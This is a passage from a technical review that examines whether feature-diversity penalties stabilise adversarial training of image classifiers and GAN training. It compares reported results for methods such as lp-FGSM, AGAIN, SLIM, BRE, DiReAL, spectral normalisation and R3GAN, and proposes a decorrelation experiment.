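| 12/255 | 80.23 / 0.00 | 61.65 / 0.00 | 62.56 / 30.17 | 71.12 / 32.13 |
| 16/255 | 74.61 / 0.00 | 69.20 / 0.00 | 52.89 / 22.50 | 58.43 / 25.89 |

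$l^p$-FGSM was the most robust method at every limit, and from 8/255 upwards it also had higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM, the only other method that never collapsed. However, such results depend heavily on the training run. RS-FGSM, for example, had 35.77% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in this table, but 0.00% under 50-step PGD in another of the paper's tables, for the same architecture, data set and limit.

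The modified attack also makes smaller changes. With $q = 1.02$, even when the gradient is spread equally across pixel values, each value moves by only 85% of the limit. Because the risk of collapse grows with perturbation size, the smaller steps may account for part of the protection. A comparison with ordinary FGSM at a slightly smaller step size would separate the two effects.

### Differences between seeds

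The clearest evidence on stability comes from the paper's ResNet-18 experiments on the FastAT Benchmark, which trains and tests fast adversarial training methods under one protocol. Some runs added a noisy start and a consistency term that penalises differences between class scores before and after the attack step. The table shows means and standard deviations over three seeds on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

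| Attack used in training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 ± 0.95 | 37.28 ± 0.30 |
| $l^p$-FGSM | 82.18 ± 0.85 | 46.77 ± 0.14 |
| FGSM, noisy start and consistency term | 71.14 ± 7.40 | 45.96 ± 5.85 |
| $l^p$-FGSM, noisy start and consistency term | 78.23 ± 0.27 | 49.62 ± 0.18 |

In the third row, one of the three runs collapsed at epoch 37, when its validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16%. The other two runs averaged 49.34% under AutoAttack, almost the same as with $l^p$-FGSM. When the extra terms were present, $l^p$-FGSM therefore hardly changed the robustness of successful runs. Its main benefits were that no run collapsed and that clean accuracy was about 3 points higher than in the successful FGSM runs. Training took only 2% longer than with plain FGSM.

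The protection wasn't complete. On CIFAR-100, $l^p$-FGSM without the extra terms collapsed late in training with the same $\beta$ of 0.04. Its reported AutoAttack accuracy of 24.27% doesn't reflect the collapse because it comes from an earlier checkpoint. In separate 200-epoch runs, the method never collapsed, but robust accuracy still declined slowly, so preventing catastrophic overfitting evidently doesn't prevent robust overfitting.

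Collapse also has possible explanations other than gradient concentration. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2023) links it to training images whose loss falls after the attack step, when it should rise. This can happen if the loss surface is so curved that the gradient points the wrong way for a step of that size. In one RS-FGSM run at 16/255, robust accuracy dropped from its peak to nearly 0% within 18 weight updates, while the number of these abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

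Leaving these examples out of training only delayed the collapse. Lin and colleagues therefore penalise the number of such examples, the fall in their loss and any unusually large change in their class scores. They report that this prevents collapse with little extra computation. The penalty acts on the network's outputs and doesn't require diverse features, so stable single-step training doesn't require diversity.

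### AGAIN and the mixing of feature statistics

Yin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *AGAIN*, claim more directly that diversity makes training more stable. They noticed that adversarially trained networks base their decisions on a slightly smaller part of the image than ordinary networks do (an average of 51.80% versus 54.86% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10). They try to enlarge this area in two ways.

Attribution span enlargement adds a small auxiliary head that, during training, multiplies each channel by a mixture of two class weights, 60% for the correct class and 40% for a randomly chosen label from the same batch. The network therefore has to classify the image partly through channels that matter to another class, which may encourage the shared features Wei and colleagues describe. At test time, the head uses the weights of the class it predicts.

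Hybrid feature fusion is the part of the method meant to increase feature diversity and make training more stable. It pairs each image with another from the batch and makes two hybrids, each with the content of one image and the channel means and standard deviations of the other. It then randomly mixes the statistics of the two originals and the two hybrids and applies the result to the first image's features.

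Each hybrid is built to have the same statistics as the image that supplied them, so the four-way mixture is only a weighted average of two images' statistics, though Yin and colleagues consider it richer than earlier mixtures. It gives the network more varied features to learn from, but it doesn't make the channels differ from one another.

The ablation used a ResNet-18 with PGD training on CIFAR-10:

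| Addition to PGD training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.25 | 42.36 | 43.75 |
| Feature fusion | 86.19 | 44.71 | 43.91 |
| Span enlargement | 86.33 | 52.74 | 53.97 |
| Both | 87.88 | 54.43 | 55.80 |

Most of the gain in robustness came from span enlargement. Feature fusion alone added 2.35 points under PGD-20. Even this gain is uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives 46.56% for PGD training with the same clean accuracy, which is higher than the result with fusion.

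The gains also shrink under AutoAttack. On a WideResNet-34-10 that already used weight perturbations (AWP), the full method raised accuracy by 12 points under C&W and 4 points under PGD-20, but only from 53.19% to 53.59% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy rose from 84.12% to 90.31%. On the ResNet-18 with PGD training, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 41.69% to 49.31%, so the benefit may depend on how strong the baseline is.

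Yin and colleagues show a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images as evidence of better generalisation. The gap is related to robust overfitting, but it doesn't show whether robustness declined late in training, and the main results don't report variation between seeds. A plot of the penultimate features also shows tighter and more clearly separated classes than with PGD training alone. If separation always caused robust overfitting, the gap should have grown. However, the plot is weak evidence of separation because such two-dimensional projections don't preserve distances reliably.

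### More varied training attacks

Gradient-diversified backpropagation varies the attack used in training instead of the network's features. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Robust Training via Gradient-diversified Backpropagation* that attacks on the output loss disturb the deepest layers too much for them to train well. As evidence, they show that the loss curves more sharply with respect to the deep layers' weights after PGD training than after ordinary training.

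They first replaced the training attack with one that makes the attacked image's deep features as different as possible from those of the clean image. Accuracy fell from 44.66% to 41.28% under PGD-20, but rose under two attacks that target intermediate layers, from 38.07% to 39.70% and from 51.21% to 56.84%.

Their full method, SLIM, keeps the output loss and adds a second term to the training attack. For each attack, it randomly picks an intermediate layer, a measure of the difference between clean and attacked features, and a weight between −1 and 1. Depending on the weight's sign, the attack pushes the features at that layer further apart or keeps them closer together. They report that adding SLIM to existing methods makes networks more robust. A wider range of training attacks could plausibly prevent a network from adapting to one kind of perturbation, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.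 But that wouldn't show that diverse hidden features have the same effect, since SLIM doesn't require the features to differ from one another.

### The missing experiment

None of the results described so far isolates how a decorrelation penalty affects the stability of adversarial training. Cheng and colleagues pushed the feature covariance matrix towards the identity during adversarial training, but they also enlarged the margins between classes. Cisse and colleagues combined orthonormal weights with one-step adversarial training, where catastrophic overfitting occurs, but they tested the networks only with FGSM, which a network still resists after such overfitting. Goldblum and colleagues changed the rank of the weights only after the main training had finished.

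A direct test would need two training schedules on CIFAR-10. Ten-step PGD for 200 epochs at 8/255 reliably produces robust overfitting, and plain FGSM at the same limit produces catastrophic overfitting. Each schedule would run with at least ten seeds and with the following additions:

- no penalty
- a penalty on the correlations between penultimate features, which the network can't lower by shrinking its activations as it can with DeCov
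- the same penalty on every hidden layer, because a well-spread last layer can't make up for a fragile earlier one
- a limit on the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which reduces stretching without making features differ
- a low-rank penalty, which should do the opposite of decorrelation

The experimenters would need to tune the penalties on separate validation images so that their best checkpoints have similar clean accuracy. For every run, they would report AutoAttack accuracy at the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under 50-step PGD after every epoch, and the effective rank of each layer on the same 10,000 images. The rank is essential because a penalty that doesn't change it can't show whether diversity affects stability, and DeCov barely changed the redundancy of ResNet50 features in the experiments by Nanda and colleagues.

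There would be good evidence that decorrelation stabilises training if it raised the rank and reduced the late decline or the number of collapses, without making the best checkpoint less robust. If the limit on singular values worked equally well, the benefit would more likely come from reduced stretching. If the low-rank penalty also worked equally well, then most likely almost any additional constraint slows memorisation.

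## Does feature diversity stabilise generative adversarial networks?

Penalties that make a discriminator's features differ have stabilised some generative adversarial networks (GANs), mostly ones that trained badly without them. Researchers have tested these penalties more directly in GANs than in adversarial training, by adding them from the start and comparing the results with unpenalised runs. The gains were small for well-tuned networks, and two strong GAN recipes from 2025 include no such penalty.

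### How redundant features could cause mode collapse

In mode collapse, the generator produces only one or a few kinds of image. In a related failure, mode dropping, it leaves out some kinds of image in the training data. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably.

The generator learns about the data only through the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to each generated image. This gradient indicates how to change the image so that it looks more real. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Improving GAN Training via Binarized Representation Entropy (BRE) Regularization*, argue that redundant features make these gradients too similar. Take a discriminator with one hidden layer of ReLU units:

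$$D(x) = \sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \nabla_x D(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} v_i w_i$$

The gradient depends only on which units are active, so it is constant wherever the same units are active. If all units are copies of one another, the gradient is either zero or one fixed vector. Three different units can be active in up to eight combinations, which allows up to eight different gradients. A final sigmoid changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

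Suppose 100 similar generated images fall in the same region. The gradient pushes them all in the same direction, which moves the cluster but does little to spread it out. The direction also stays the same as the images approach the real data, so a large step can carry them past it. Training may then oscillate, or the generator may stop producing some kinds of image it had already learned.

The ordinary loss doesn't discourage the discriminator from relying on a few features, because the discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones. Early in training, when the generated images are poor, a few features are enough.

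### Binarised representation entropy

Cao and colleagues' penalty, binarised representation entropy (BRE), encourages the discriminator to have a different combination of active units for each image. Let $s_{k,i}$ be +1 if unit $i$ is active on image $k$ and −1 otherwise, and let $s_k$ be the list of these signs for all $d$ units in a layer. For a batch of $K$ images, the penalty is the sum of two terms:

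$$R_{\text{ME}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,i}\Big)^2, \qquad R_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{|s_j\cdot s_k|}{d}$$

The first term is 0 when every unit is active on exactly half the images. The second compares the patterns of different images, but it also reduces the correlation between units. If every unit is active half the time, the expected value of $(s_j\cdot s_k)^2$ for two independently drawn images is

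$$d + \sum_{i\neq t}\mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_t)^2$$

which is $d$ plus twice the DeCov loss of the signs. In the earlier example with three units and four inputs, $R_{\text{AC}}$ is 0.56 when unit b copies unit a, and 0.33 when all three are uncorrelated.

Using signs instead of the activations themselves has two advantages. The signs determine which linear region an image falls in, and therefore the gradient that the generator receives. They also don't change when all activations shrink, so the network can't lower the penalty that way, as it can with the DeCov loss.

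The sign function has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with $h/(|h|+\epsilon)$, where $h$ is the value before the ReLU. Cao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to a thousandth of the average $|h|$, which keeps the penalty independent of scale. They also ignore pairs of images with $|s_j\cdot s_k|/d$ below $3/\sqrt d$, because independent units would produce values of that size by chance.

The BRE penalty is applied to the discriminator's middle layers but not to its last hidden layer, where highly varied patterns might make it hard for a linear output to separate real from generated images. It is computed on generated images and on random blends of real and generated ones, which are meant to cover the region that the generator may move through next.

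A low BRE penalty does not guarantee high entropy. If 512 units are each active half the time and every pair is independent, their joint entropy could be as low as about 9 bits, out of a maximum of 512. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty encourages entropy only weakly.

### What the BRE experiments found

In the first experiment, a small GAN learned to produce points from several clusters in a plane. Plots show that BRE divided the plane into many more regions. The generator missed fewer clusters and stopped oscillating after finding one.

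Cao and colleagues tested BRE on CIFAR-10 with DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, and three modified versions of it. They reported the Inception score, which is higher when a pretrained classifier classifies each generated image confidently and the images cover many classes. WGAN-GP is a competing method that keeps the length of the discriminator's gradient close to 1.

| Architecture | No penalty | BRE on one layer | BRE on several layers | WGAN-GP | WGAN-GP with BRE on one layer |
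|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DCGAN | 6.59 | 6.69 | 6.73 | 6.33 | – |
| Densely connected discriminator | 6.37 | 6.63 | 6.57 | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| ReLU discriminator | 5.54 | 6.25 | 6.77 | 5.96 | 6.21 |
| Equal numbers of filters in both networks | 5.13 | 6.04 | 7.06 | 6.70 | 6.45 |

BRE helped most where ordinary training did worst. It raised the score by 1.93 when the two networks had equal numbers of filters. For the standard DCGAN, it raised the score by only 0.14, less than the reported spread of 0.18 without BRE. Over ten runs, the standard network still learned faster early on with BRE. Adding BRE to WGAN-GP raised the score in one comparison and lowered it in two, so the benefits of the two methods don't simply add up.

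Binarisation mattered too. When Cao and colleagues replaced the scale-free approximation with tanh, which depends on scale, the score fell from 6.77 to 6.38 with the ReLU discriminator and from 7.06 to 6.35 with equal numbers of filters.

The best evidence on stability comes from long runs on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Cao and colleagues ran the same random seeds with and without BRE, and far fewer runs diverged with it. BRE also gave a higher final score on CIFAR-10 when a tenfold increase in the learning rate made training unstable. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, a GAN trained without the penalty had less correlated activation patterns under stable settings than under unstable ones. This fits the theory, but instability could also cause the correlation.

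Penalising similar gradients directly didn't work in preliminary tests. In a ReLU network, two images with the same activation pattern have parallel gradients. A gradient penalty has difficulty separating them because it acts only through the units that are already active, whereas BRE also acts on the inactive ones.

### Diversity-regularised adversarial learning

Ayinde, Nishihama and Zurada (2019), in *Diversity Regularized Adversarial Learning*, penalise similar weights in both networks. Their method, DiReAL, scales the weights of each filter to length 1 and computes the cosine $\Omega_{ij}$ between every pair of filters in a layer. The penalty for one network is

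$$J = \sum_{\text{layers}}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j}\Omega_{ij}^2\,M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\Omega_{ij}|\geq\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because the cosine is squared, opposite filters incur the same penalty as identical ones. Ayinde and colleagues use the threshold $\tau$ to allow some similarity, so that filters can share features such as the wheels of cars and trucks. With $\tau = 0.5$, the value used on MNIST, two filters at 45° add 0.5 to the penalty, while two at 70° add nothing.

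DiReAL is described as a penalty on correlated features, but it acts on weights, and dissimilar weights can still produce correlated activations. The plots of diversity show only the penalty itself. We would expect training to lower a quantity it was minimising, so these plots don't show that the hidden features became more diverse.

The main evidence for stability comes from a DCGAN trained on MNIST for 100 epochs. Without DiReAL, its output began to collapse around epoch 45, and the generator's filters became much more similar at about the same time. The network trained with DiReAL did not collapse. *Diversity Regularized Adversarial Deep Learning*, another version of the paper, plots the generator's penalty on an axis that runs to 25,000 without DiReAL and to 400 with it. The timing doesn't show whether similar filters caused the collapse or resulted from it, and Ayinde and colleagues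 don't report how often either network collapsed across seeds.

The CIFAR-10 experiments averaged Inception scores over five runs and also combined DiReAL with four ways of normalising the discriminator's weights or activations. Real images scored 9.04.

| Normalisation | Without DiReAL | With DiReAL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 ± 0.15 | 4.17 ± 0.03 |
| Weight normalisation | 4.66 ± 0.14 | 4.68 ± 0.06 |
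| Batch normalisation | 5.48 ± 0.19 | 5.48 ± 0.15 |
| Layer normalisation | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 5.64 ± 0.15 |
| Spectral normalisation | 6.50 ± 0.30 | 6.87 ± 0.12 |

DiReAL alone did worse than any of the four normalisation methods. Combining it with layer normalisation raised the score by 0.59 and with spectral normalisation by 0.37, but it added almost nothing to the other two. The networks with spectral normalisation had a different, eight-layer discriminator, which may explain part of their advantage. For STL-10 and CelebA, the paper shows sample images but no scores.

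### Spectral normalisation and orthogonal weights

Spectral normalisation divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its largest singular value. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to stop the discriminator's output from changing too abruptly, because abrupt changes can leave the generator without a useful gradient. They also argue that it lets the discriminator use more features than some alternatives do.

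Weight normalisation, for example, fixes the length of each unit's weight vector and therefore the sum of the layer's squared singular values. The layer can stretch an input most when one singular value accounts for the whole sum, as with the identical rows in the Parseval example. A discriminator that separates images better by stretching one direction more must therefore stretch others less. Spectral normalisation limits only the largest singular value, so the others can grow up to that limit without any of them having to shrink.

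Spectral normalisation allows more features but doesn't guarantee them, because dividing a matrix by a constant leaves the ratios of its singular values unchanged. Any gain in diversity has to come from later training. In *Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained GANs with spectral normalisation in 26 settings, and 10 of them collapsed. In all 10, most of the discriminator's singular values also fell sharply, which didn't happen in the other 16. On CIFAR-10, 7 of the 10 settings with narrower discriminators collapsed, compared with none of the 10 with wider ones.

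In one run that Liu and colleagues examined closely, the scores and singular values both began to fall at about 20,000 steps, so the timing can't show which caused the other. They therefore intervened by raising the smaller singular values before normalising. The table shows what each method does to a layer with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. For spectral regularisation, it assumes the simpler of their two variants, set to raise the second value.

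| Method | Singular values |
|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Spectral regularisation | 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Exactly orthonormal weights | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Liu and colleagues report that spectral regularisation prevented collapse in every setting where spectral normalisation had failed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that using too few directions contributes to collapse. However, raising the singular values also strengthens the signals that pass through the discriminator, which may also explain the improvement. They also treat any rapid decline in performance as mode collapse, so some of the failures under spectral normalisation may not have involved a loss of variety.

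Miyato and colleagues object that orthonormal weights, by using every direction equally, discard what the network has learned about which directions matter. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, uses a looser penalty that reduces the cosine similarity between filters without fixing their lengths. This penalty resembles DiReAL without a threshold, but its purpose is to help generators tolerate the redrawing of unusually large values in their random input, which improves individual images but reduces variety. With the penalty, 60% of the models tolerated this, compared with 16% without it. This is evidence that the penalty makes the generator smoother, but not that it makes training more stable.

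### Do recent GANs still use diversity penalties?

R3GAN, a simplified GAN from 2025, doesn't use one. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combine a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one with two penalties on the length of the discriminator's gradient, one at real images and one at generated images. They tested combinations of these on StackedMNIST, which has 1,000 kinds of image:

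| Loss | Gradient penalty | Kinds of image produced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | real images only | training diverged |
| Relative | real images only | training diverged |
| Ordinary | real and generated images | 693 |
| Relative | real and generated images | 1,000 |

In this experiment, the gradient penalties made training stable and the relative loss restored the missing variety. Huang and colleagues attribute mode dropping to the ordinary loss, which rewards the generator for moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and generated images. The relative loss compares each generated image with a real one, which effectively keeps a boundary near every real image. By this account, redundant features need not be the cause of mode dropping.

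R3GAN also drops an older technique for increasing diversity, which gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary. In earlier work, that technique raised the number of kinds of image generated on StackedMNIST only from 857 to 881.

*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) uses the same relative loss with approximate versions of both gradient penalties. It also trains the discriminator to match the features of a pretrained vision network, which may enrich the discriminator's features but doesn't explicitly decorrelate them. The largest model reached a Fréchet Inception distance (FID) of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, better than the other one-step generators in the comparison. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Neither paper tested adding BRE or DiReAL, so the results show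 that GANs can work well without these two penalties but not whether adding them would help.

*BinGAN* (Zieba, El-Gaaly and colleagues, 2018) adapted BRE to learn short binary codes for matching and retrieving images, rather than to stabilise GANs.

*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) applies the idea behind feature diversity in another form. It trains a one-step image generator against a discriminator that takes features from a frozen vision network as input. A random mixing of these features, originally drawn once and then fixed, is meant to stop the discriminator from relying on a few dominant directions. But random mixing amplifies some directions more than others. In the paper's simplified model, the generator takes a hundred times as long to correct errors along a direction that is amplified a tenth as much as another.

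With fixed mixing, image quality improved quickly and then deteriorated. When Li and colleagues replaced the mixing in a trained discriminator with a new random one, the gap between its scores for real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. The discriminator had therefore specialised in one view of the features. Using a new random mixing every 5,000 steps during training lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08 and prevented the late deterioration. Two common data augmentation methods lowered it only to 14.46 and 14.38.

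This is good evidence that relying on one fixed view of the features can harm long GAN training. However, ROAD varies the view over time instead of making the features differ from one another, and Li and colleagues didn't measure covariance or rank. Diversity also wasn't enough to keep training stable, since their discriminator collapsed without spectral normalisation and other limits on how strongly it could respond to changes.

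Other recent penalties act on the generator. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes one that limits the spectral norm of groups of batch-normalisation parameters. The penalty also decorrelates these parameters and prevents collapse within particular classes.

*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) addresses generators that turn many different random inputs into nearly the same image. An extra network tries to identify which input in the batch produced each image, and the generator trains to make this easier. On a set of clusters in a plane, the share of real points with generated points nearby was 0.08 for an ordinary GAN, 0.28 with a gradient penalty, 0.48 with pairing and 0.86 with both. R3GAN also collapsed in this way on the paper's artificial data, so its newer loss hasn't completely solved the problem of variety.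 Pairing makes the outputs differ, but the generator's hidden features could remain redundant.

### Why this doesn't show resistance to adversarial examples

None of these experiments measures robust accuracy. They train the discriminator against a generator, which can produce any image, and never test the discriminator against perturbations of bounded size, such as 8/255. Inception scores and FID measure the quality and variety of generated images, so a GAN could improve on both while its discriminator remained easy to fool with small perturbations.

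Gradients also serve different purposes in the two kinds of training. A GAN's discriminator should provide gradients that help improve the generator, whereas an attacker who follows a robust classifier's gradients should gain little. BRE could also make a classifier's robustness harder to evaluate. It divides the space of images into more linear regions, so the gradient may change direction over shorter distances, which can cause gradient masking.

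The experiment closest to robust classification used a discriminator that also learned to classify CIFAR-10 images from 1,000 labelled examples. Cao and colleagues found that BRE lowered its clean test error from 17.42% to 16.98%, a difference smaller than the reported spread of about 0.5 points. They didn't test the discriminator on perturbed images.
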